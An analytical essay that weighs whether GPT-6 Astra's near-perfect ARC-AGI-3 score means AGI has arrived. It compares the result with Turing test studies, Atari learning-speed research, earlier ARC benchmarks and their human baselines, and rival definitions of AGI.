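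Because the five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, along with LLaMa. Models also passed as human in the longer conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

Interrogators mostly didn't conduct the wide-ranging examination Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on how a witness wrote, such as whether there was a typo. Some correctly picked the human because that witness didn't know something. To pass as human, a model with encyclopedic knowledge therefore has to leave some of it out of its answers, which is nearly the opposite of the difficulty Turing expected machines to have.

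Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and so show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who deny they have passed. Jones and Bergen (2025) argued that the test measures how humanlike a machine is and doesn't measure intelligence directly. Bergen later told UC San Diego that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures".

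That is not necessarily a retreat, because critics had doubted the Turing test long before any machine passed it. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Others had set stricter terms in advance. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules require three judges to each interview every candidate for two hours. Anyone who holds out for the Kurzweil–Kapor version is applying a standard more than twenty years old.

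GPT-4.5 has many of the abilities Turing wanted, such as writing a sonnet, doing arithmetic and talking about nearly any subject. But Turing test scores didn't track these abilities. GPT-4o knows vastly more than ELIZA and reasons far better, yet it did no better on the test. Adding a paragraph about slang and shyness to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled its score without making it more intelligent. So it is fair to conclude that a short Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence, but unfair to dismiss everything else these models can do on that basis.

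### Learning speed in video games

A chess match or a Turing test measures how well a machine performs, regardless of how long it took to prepare. Research on video games is closer to the ARC-AGI-3 milestone because it also measures how fast a machine learns.

In 2015, DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a program called DQN that learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. To compare games with very different scoring, researchers in this field usually calculate

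$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{machine} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

so that 0% is as good as pressing buttons at random and 100% is as good as a person. The "person" is usually one professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN scored at least 75% by this measure on 29 of the games.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues objected in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that DQN had played each game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human tester. Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, avoids animals and cold water, and has to get inside before the temperature drops too far. DQN scored less than 10% of the human level on it. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the tester after playing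 for 15 to 20 minutes.

A later program eventually beat the tester's score at Frostbite, but after five hours it was still playing almost at random. Lake and colleagues therefore wanted machines to match people's *learning curve*, or how their performance improves from the first minute. They also wanted machines to adapt to new goals. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, finish each level at the last second, or touch every ice floe exactly once, while a program that has only learned to score points generally has to start again.

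### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero seemed to close much of the gap with human learning efficiency in 2021. Ye, Liu and colleagues report in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that it learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each, about as much practice as the human tester had. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, its mean score was about 190% and its median was about 110%.

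The average is misleading because a few games dominate it. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, EfficientZero did about 14 times as well as the tester, which alone adds more than 50 percentage points to the average. On Frostbite, which Lake and colleagues had chosen as the challenge, EfficientZero did only about 5% as well as the tester.

Even 100% on every game after two hours would not show that a machine learns like a person. Suppose a person and a machine improve as follows (the numbers are invented):

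| Minutes of play | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 80% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% |
| 120 | 100% | 100% |

A test at the two-hour mark would give the person and the machine equal scores and miss how differently they learned. The person was competent after 20 minutes and spent the rest of the time refining their play, while the machine was nearly useless for at least the first half hour. If the game changed every 20 minutes, the person would do well and the machine would hardly score. ARC-AGI-3 captures this difference by counting actions from the first move.

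The comparison was also unfair to EfficientZero in one respect, because it began each game with no knowledge of objects, gravity or games, while the tester had a lifetime of experience with all three. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge, which makes EfficientZero's two hours more impressive. But the two hours don't include the computation it used to train repeatedly on its recorded moves and to search through simulated future moves while it played.

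### Machines that did learn new games at human speed

Two other projects come much closer to ARC-AGI-3's idea of human efficiency. In the first, Tsividis and colleagues compared how people and programs explore unfamiliar games. They reported in 2021 that their program, EMPA, learned 90 simple Atari-style games about as efficiently as people, within minutes of play.

EMPA could do this because its designers had built in much of what it needed. It received a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. It wrote its theories about each game in the same kind of language that the researchers used to write the games, so it could always express the right theory. It still had to find that theory, which it did efficiently, but it couldn't do anything outside this family of games.

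DeepMind took the opposite approach with AdA, an agent it presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects combine according to rules that may be hidden. It might have to discover, for example, that bringing two objects together produces the one it needs. A player gets several trials at the same task, and researchers measure the improvement from one trial to the next. On hand-made tasks that AdA had not seen in training, it improved about as quickly as human players, so "human-level" referred to the speed of adaptation, measured in minutes of play.

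AdA's neural network stayed fixed during these trials. It adapted by using a memory of what had happened so far, as a language model does when it plays ARC-AGI-3. It had learned to do this by practicing for billions of frames on tasks from the same enormous, computer-generated collection.

Chollet had warned that developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or with data. EMPA and AdA suggest that they can produce fast learning in the same two ways, if it only has to work within one family of tasks. This is the most awkward precedent for the milestone, because both programs learned new games at roughly human speed years before Astra did, yet neither could learn much else. Few people mentioned AGI in connection with them. On the second question, they were right not to, because both programs lacked the wider abilities.

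Unlike the 2021 and 2023 systems, Astra can also write software and hold a conversation. But if matching human learning speed on new games was weak evidence of general intelligence then, it can't be strong evidence by itself now, so the case that Astra is generally intelligent has to rest mainly on its other abilities.

### What researchers had forecast

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, helped run a survey of 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Two of the survey's milestones concern learning speed:

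- A system beats human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, with no knowledge specific to the game. The median forecast was 6.6 years, or about the start of 2023.
- A system plays a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The system may have trained on other games. The median forecast was 12.4 years, or late 2028.

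The first date has passed without a clear result. EfficientZero practiced for two hours, six times the permitted amount, and was compared with a professional instead of novices. Today's leading models probably couldn't settle the matter either. Their training data includes text about Atari games, so they don't meet the condition about game-specific knowledge.

The second item is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 tests, but its task is much broader. A random computer game might depend on reflexes, dialogue or real-time strategy, all of which ARC Prize excluded. The closest published test is AI GameStore, but it did not include any of the models that have reached parity on ARC-AGI-3. The forecast is therefore still unresolved, and its median date is about two years away.

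### The first ARC benchmark

Chollet's own benchmark is the most direct precedent because the same people made the claims, ran the tests and judged the results. In 2019 he speculated that a program with human-level ability on his puzzles could probably do roughly what human thought can do. By 2024, ARC Prize was saying on its website that a solution would be a stepping stone toward AGI and would matter more than the discovery of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

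The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. From then until early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score rose only to about 34% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one.

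In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. But he also wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI" and that he didn't think o3 was AGI. The model still failed some puzzles that people found very easy. He predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%.

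Chollet said that he and his colleagues had repeated the caveat dozens of times that year, which suggests they weren't moving the goalposts. Stronger evidence is that they began work on the replacement, ARC-AGI-2, in late 2021, when no program could solve even half the original puzzles, so it can't have been a reaction to o3.

They had also found real faults by then. Some of the puzzles could be solved by blind search, which made them a poor test of the flexible reasoning they were supposed to measure. No single entry in the 2020 competition got far, but together the entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fitted. By the end of 2024, a combination of many cheap entries could reach 81%.

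But ARC Prize is partly responsible for the public expecting more. The foundation renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI, which Chollet and colleagues say was to avoid confusion with other tests called ARC. The name, the prize for beating the test, and a website that likens its solution to the Transformer all encourage people to think that whatever beats it is an AGI.

### Did ARC-AGI-1 mark the arrival of reasoning models?

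In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) claimed that the first version was "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" when AI moved beyond memorization. The claim refers to the arrival of o3, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize argues that identifying this change was more useful than detecting AGI.

Ordinary language models did badly on the puzzles however large they became. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though such models were improving rapidly on many other tests. The jump to 75.7% with o3 suggested that something other than size had changed.

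But the words "only" and "exact" overstate the case. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, three months before the o3 result, and reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Anyone watching mathematics scores could see that something had changed. On ARC-AGI-1, however, ARC Prize found that the preview version of o1 did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model.

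OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. This weakens a reply ARC Prize could make, that its puzzles are all different, whereas a model might get better at mathematics just by practising it. The size of the jump in o3's score also depended on how much computation it used, and the version OpenAI eventually released scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC-AGI-1 provided good evidence that reasoning models could handle unfamiliar problems much better than earlier models, but it wasn't the first sign that reasoning models had arrived.

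o3's result did signal a broad advance, since reasoning models soon earned gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad and became useful programmers. ARC Prize (2025) later compared the invention of such reasoning with that of the Transformer, which is close to what it had promised on its website. But the next two benchmarks showed that these models lacked the general ability to learn new things that Chollet was looking for.

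### The second benchmark, and an argument about the average person

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search. Solving one might require applying several rules at once, or a rule whose effect depends on the context. At launch, ARC Prize wrote that beating it would demonstrate "both a high level of adaptability and high efficiency". Chollet's prediction about o3 proved correct by a wide margin. The released version scored 3.0% in May 2025, which ARC Prize considered too low to be meaningful.

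The gap closed within a year. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54% in December 2025, from a version of Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that checks and improves its answers. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and over 96% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. The family of models that includes Astra later scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

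Whether these scores are above or below human level depends on which humans they are compared with. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human performance at 98% on the first version and 100% on the second, but neither figure describes an average person. The 98% comes from one of two people who originally tested the hidden puzzles (the other scored 97%). The 100% rests on a two-person standard like the one for ARC-AGI-3.

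LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people recruited online on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. With three attempts at each puzzle, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. These and ARC Prize's own figures give very different ideas of human performance:

| Puzzles | What the figure measures | Human score |
|---|---|---|
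| ARC-AGI-1, hidden | Two individual testers | 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Average person, three attempts | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average person, in the launch post | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Successful attempts, out of all attempts | 66% |
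| ARC-AGI-2 | Success rate averaged over puzzles | 75% |

The averages are also uncertain. About a quarter of the people who worked on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing, and LeGris and colleagues estimate that the true average is between 55.9% and 68.9%. Online workers may not have tried very hard for the $10 they were paid. The ARC-AGI-2 figure of 75% probably overstates how well people do on the puzzles used to score models, because ARC Prize put puzzles that nearly everyone solved into the training set, which isn't scored.

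People and AI can be compared directly on ARC-AGI-1. On the same 400 evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each, people averaged 60.2% and o3 scored 82.8% in its cheaper setting, so AI had passed the average person on this test by December 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, AI had passed every average in the table by February 2026. But no model in ARC Prize's results has reached the 100% on the leaderboard, and it isn't clear that any individual person has either.

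So in 2026 a critic could cite ARC Prize's leaderboard to argue that machines were still below human level on these puzzles, or its data to argue that machines had overtaken people. ARC Prize improved on this with ARC-AGI-3 by publishing a rule for the human baseline, but it changed the rule three weeks after launch.

The efficiency requirement was just as hard to define. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at a cost of $13.62 per puzzle, less than the $17 ARC Prize paid its human testers but more than the $2 to $5 it thought people would really need. The best score in the 2025 competition, where entries had a small computing budget, was 24%. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that scoring high on the puzzles was now mostly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas.

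They also suspected that familiarity with ARC puzzles had raised the scores. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the view that something was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve most of the puzzles in both earlier versions but scored below 1% on the new games. Even if the harness accounted for part of that low score, a model that had fully acquired the human ability to handle new problems should have done better. Judged by the second question, ARC Prize was justified in replacing both benchmarks.

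### A milestone that can always move

After o3, Chollet proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on any one benchmark. He wrote that "you'll know AGI is here" when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Kamradt gave Scientific American a variation on this criterion.

Chollet stated the criterion in advance, and it calls for building the next benchmark, so ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of inventing a new demand each time a model succeeds. But the criterion doesn't specify when to stop looking for gaps between people and AI. A designer who fails to find one this year can try again next year, and an outsider can't easily tell whether AI has caught up or the designer just hasn't thought of the right task.

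ARC Prize's standard that tasks be "easy for regular humans" should limit this, but it has loosened. Chollet and colleagues write that people could often solve the original puzzles almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires some deliberate thought. However, LeGris and colleagues found that even the original puzzles took people several minutes, including the time to draw the answer. In ARC-AGI-3, people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, so those games are not easy for regular humans in the ordinary sense.

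This drift is evidence of progress. If designers once needed only a simple puzzle to find a task the best AI couldn't do, and now have to use games that many people fail, the gap between AI and people has narrowed. The drift also has a practical limit, because once the typical person can't do a task, a machine's failure at it no longer shows that the machine lacks something everyone has. To keep the criterion credible, ARC Prize would have to say beforehand what share of ordinary people must succeed at a task for it to count as easy, and report how many candidate tasks it tried on AI before finding ones that AI couldn't do.

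## Would other definitions of artificial general intelligence accept this milestone?

Most other definitions would not accept this milestone. The main alternatives to ARC Prize's definition are based on how much a system can do, and usually not on how quickly it learned. None of them treats a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as enough for AGI.

Someone who defines artificial general intelligence differently might still accept that a machine had achieved it if the machine met ARC Prize's full definition, which covers every skill a person can learn. But they might attach little importance to a score on 55 small games.

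### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work and able to do that work without a person directing every step.

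A definition based on doing most jobs better than people doesn't require human learning efficiency, since a system that needed separate training for each job would still qualify.

Learning efficiency isn't quite enough either, even if it extends to every human skill. People start new jobs as beginners, and a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as they do might need the equivalent of medical school before it could work as a doctor. Once one copy had qualified, though, its developers could run thousands more. A machine that met ARC Prize's full definition would probably meet the Charter's eventually, at least for work that doesn't require a body, but that could take years.

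The evidence that Astra meets the Charter's definition is incomplete. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps. These scores show progress, but without human scores on the same tasks, they can't show that Astra outperforms people.

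They also come from OpenAI, which Constantin says revised five of its published metrics after the launch. The Swiss newspaper Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* adds that the launch included no single GDPval result that would settle the question. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of real occupational tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about autonomy, since nobody tells the player what to do. But employees usually know what their employer wants, and the hard part is doing it well.

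### Matching the range of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a broader standard with colleagues in *A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built up from a century of test results. It gives them ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

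- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

By their count, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These figures predate ARC-AGI-3, so they don't show how Astra would do.

This definition requires some ability to learn, because it includes both on-the-spot reasoning and storing memories. But it doesn't count how many actions a system needs. Matching people on ARC-AGI-3 would also contribute only a small part of the total, because the games mainly test on-the-spot reasoning, along with some vision and working memory. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total to 67% at most.

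GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, its worst result. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this, because nothing a player learns has to last beyond one game. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a weakness with a workaround, such as using a very long context window in place of real long-term memory. They might say the same about the conversation summaries that helped Astra reach 99.9%. Those summaries help a model get through one game, but they don't give it a lasting memory of what it learned.

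The two definitions also treat an uneducated learner differently. ARC Prize would call a machine an AGI if it could learn anything as efficiently as a person, even if it had only just started learning. Hendrycks and colleagues would not, because it would lack the knowledge of a well-educated adult. Conversely, ARC Prize would reject a machine that had all ten abilities but needed far more practice than a person to pick up a new trade.

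### Levels instead of a finish line

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The higher levels are "Expert" (90th percentile), "Virtuoso" (99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general version.

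Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level, Emerging AGI. By one reading of their scheme, then, a weak form of AGI existed three years before Astra. Their more demanding milestone is Competent AGI.

The general levels in Morris and colleagues' framework cover a wide range of non-physical tasks and explicitly include learning new skills. A system that couldn't learn would therefore fall short, but they don't specify how fast it has to learn. Beating the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 would show a high level of performance on one kind of task, so a claim of generality would need separate evidence.

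Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework divides general intelligence into separate abilities, including learning, and compares systems with people on each, which gives a profile instead of a single score. A system like Astra might look excellent at learning short games but much weaker on other abilities, and an average would hide the difference.

### Fast learning without human generality

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues would rather drop the term AGI, but theirs is the rival position closest to ARC Prize's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that people are not truly general, so copying the range of human abilities is a poor goal. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also fill gaps where people have no ability. How quickly a system adapts to new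 tasks matters a great deal on this view.

Chollet agrees that human intelligence is general only within limits and that learning matters more than skill. But he concludes that researchers should use the human range, while Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to stop there or to cover all of it. A machine that learned biology at a hundred times human speed but never managed to play r11l could be a great success by their standard and still fail his.

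One proposal is about important tasks and treats matching human efficiency as only a point along the way. ARC-AGI-3 is badly suited to measuring progress beyond that point, because its score gives almost no credit for beating the human baseline by a wide margin. Astra used about half as many actions per level as the people who set the baseline, which is more relevant to this proposal, but it did so in games that have no practical importance.

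### The claim that AGI arrived earlier

Before any system did well on these games, some people already thought AGI had arrived. Semafor noted at the benchmark's launch that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had both recently said it had.

In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading language models of the time were a crude form of general intelligence, which later models would improve. They pointed out that these models could discuss nearly any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn from instructions or examples in a prompt. They acknowledged that the models had serious flaws, but said the same was true of ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

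If the AI systems tested were already generally intelligent, their scores below 1% in March 2026 showed only that a general intelligence can be very bad at something. That isn't absurd, since people are also bad at many things, such as finding the longest route through a set of points.

The comparison with ENIAC has a weakness. ENIAC was slow, but its operators could in principle program it to carry out any calculation that fitted in the machine, whereas many mental tasks could not be taught to a 2023 language model just by explaining them. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved only 5% of the original ARC puzzles, far fewer than the average person. The models were the first machines to be general in the range of subjects they could handle, but their ability to learn was much less general. Whether they qualified as AGI depends on which kind of generality one cares about.

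### What OpenAI's president claimed for Astra

Greg Brockman used several standards for AGI at once when he spoke at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the press briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that he now thought of it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

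When asked directly, Brockman said that he personally thought they had reached AGI, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is therefore a fair summary of his belief, though it leaves out his qualifications. It would be wrong as a summary of OpenAI's position, because the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

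According to Blick, Brockman argued that the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, using the same software interfaces that people use. This argument rests on breadth and usefulness, so it is much closer to the Charter's definition than to Chollet's. It could still hold if ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be a poor test, but it would fail if Astra turned out to be unreliable at work. Constantin's later article therefore oversimplifies when it describes OpenAI as having declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score.

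Brockman never says what would prove him wrong. Blick calls his shift convenient, because nobody can refute a feeling. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it now that no contract depends on it. But the end of the contractual trigger also removes one financial reason to make or withhold the claim. Even so, a claim about AGI is weak evidence if whoever makes it loses nothing by doing so and offers no test of it.

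### Why ARC Prize refused to call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. It accepted that Astra had met the games' challenge of working out how an unfamiliar world behaves and achieving goals in it without instructions. But it refused to call this AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are narrow and closed. The founders, Chollet and Knoop, both reviewed ARC Prize's post before publication, so it can reasonably be read as their view too. Knoop separately said that the evidence for AGI was lacking.

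ARC Prize could have given another reason. According to its web page on the ARC-AGI Series, an AGI must adapt to problems that "its creators (developers) did not anticipate". OpenAI's developers anticipated ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark had been public for more than five months when Astra came out, and ynet reports that Astra's training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, five weeks after the public games appeared. The score therefore can't establish that Astra meets the part of ARC Prize's definition about unanticipated problems, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

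Kamradt told Push to Talk that ARC Prize always asks companies whether they have trained on ARC and, if so, how. The foundation's post on Astra doesn't include an answer. Publishing one would help outsiders judge how new the games were to the model, though they would have to trust the company's answer.

Brockman and ARC Prize both regard Astra as a major advance, and neither claims that the games prove AGI. They disagree about what "AGI" means. A person could consistently accept everything ARC Prize reports about Astra and still call it an AGI because of the work it can do.

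### Did ARC Prize change its criterion?

People who think ARC Prize has moved the goalposts have some material to work with. The foundation has described the relationship between its benchmark and AGI differently at different times:

| Date | Where | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Preview web page | We can declare AGI once a system matches human learning efficiency |
| 25 March 2026 | Launch announcement | People score 100% and leading AI systems 0.26%; no caveat about high scores |
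| 20 April 2026 | Revised technical paper | The gap between AI and AGI is a moving target, so new benchmarks will be necessary |
| By early July 2026 | Interview with a game developer | Saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI |
| 3 September 2026 | Report on Astra | Saturation is not proof, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI |

The case against ARC Prize rests mostly on the preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*. It stated when we could declare AGI, described the benchmark as the first evaluation to measure "human-like intelligence in AI", and explained that the games would compare how efficiently machines and people acquire skills. A reader who put these statements together would conclude that a machine matching people on the games was an AGI.

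Other statements encouraged the same conclusion. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. If so, a leaderboard with several scores near 100% suggests that those models are almost there, which ARC Prize doesn't believe. Chollet had already claimed in the abstract of his 2019 paper that his puzzles allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between AI systems and people.

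ARC Prize also had no new information about the limits of its games in September, because it had itself chosen their fixed rules, definite goals and small grid. If those choices make a perfect score inconclusive, they already did when ARC Prize wrote the preview page.

The defence is that ARC Prize always distinguished its definition of AGI from its benchmark. In the technical paper, AGI requires the ability to learn any human skill, while beating ARC-AGI-3 requires only matching human action efficiency on the private games. In the same paper, ARC Prize expects new versions of the benchmark to follow the third.

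The caveat is older than Astra. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." He added that we could be very confident AGI had not arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved. No leading model had yet scored 1% when the interview appeared, so it predates the July 2026 scores. ARC Prize says it made the same point at launch, but its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't include it.

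Chollet has distinguished success on the ARC-AGI benchmarks from AGI since at least December 2024, when he wrote in his announcement of o3's result that the first benchmark was not an acid test for AGI. A few weeks later, he wrote on Bluesky that passing it showed that a system had some ability to reason about new problems, but showed little about how close the system was to a person. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, he told Fast Company, according to Semafor, that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress *towards* AGI.

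ARC Prize was interested in open-ended innovation before Astra's success. It had written in the technical paper that machines able to adapt well enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach".

The changes ARC Prize made to the test also seem inconsistent with a wish to keep machines from passing. In April it made the human baseline easier to match, and after July's dispute over memory it also began publishing results that used the companies' own memory features. Kamradt had earlier said that an AGI would not need a harness. If ARC Prize had kept to that standard, it could have cited Astra's 62.7% and denied that any system had reached human parity. Instead it announced parity based on the more favourable condition.

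The list of abilities the games are supposed to test has also changed, though this has attracted less attention. The preview page listed exploration, acting on what one perceives, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The technical paper lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, and doesn't explain why memory and alignment were dropped. If memory had stayed on the list, it would have been harder to treat a score achieved with a company's memory features as the main comparison with people.

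On balance, ARC Prize didn't change its definition to exclude Astra. Its earlier mistake was to write about the benchmark as though matching humans on the games were the same as matching human learning efficiency in general. Kamradt's own argument shows why the difference matters. He told Push to Talk that ARC Prize makes a falsifiable claim: people can do these problems and AI can't, so we don't have AGI. Astra can do them, so ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but Astra's success isn't a reason to affirm it either.

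The people who built the games also misjudged what it would take to beat them. Donkers, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, expected that it would take a completely new kind of system, perhaps one that didn't use the training method behind every current model. He didn't think a large laboratory would succeed by spending more money and computation, but a large laboratory beat the games within six months of launch. If ARC Prize's staff had privately expected that only something like an AGI could win, the winning system gave them a reason to revise that expectation.

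### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize set 2 November as the deadline for entries to its 2026 competition and 4 December for announcing the results. Entries play the fully private games with limited computation, so the results will show how far small, open systems have come, but not whether the leading commercial models are AGIs.

ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or designs its successor, in the next generation of benchmarks. Its post on Astra gives no format or date for them.

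Testing scientific discovery and the ability to improve AI models would address real gaps in ARC-AGI-3, but neither fits easily with how ARC Prize has worked so far. Its design principle is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and its web page describes tasks that people solve effortlessly. Most people have never made a scientific discovery, and very few could improve an AI model. ARC Prize could not bring ten members of the public to a testing centre for 90 minutes and expect two of them to succeed at either.

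The foundation writes that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation. This is true of humanity as a whole, but most individuals do not innovate in this way in a given week. A machine's failure on a test of open-ended innovation could therefore no longer rule out AGI in the way the low scores of March 2026 did.

Open-ended tasks would also be hard to score. They have no fixed winning state, so someone has to judge whether the system's output is new and valuable. Judges may disagree, and a company could train its models to please them.
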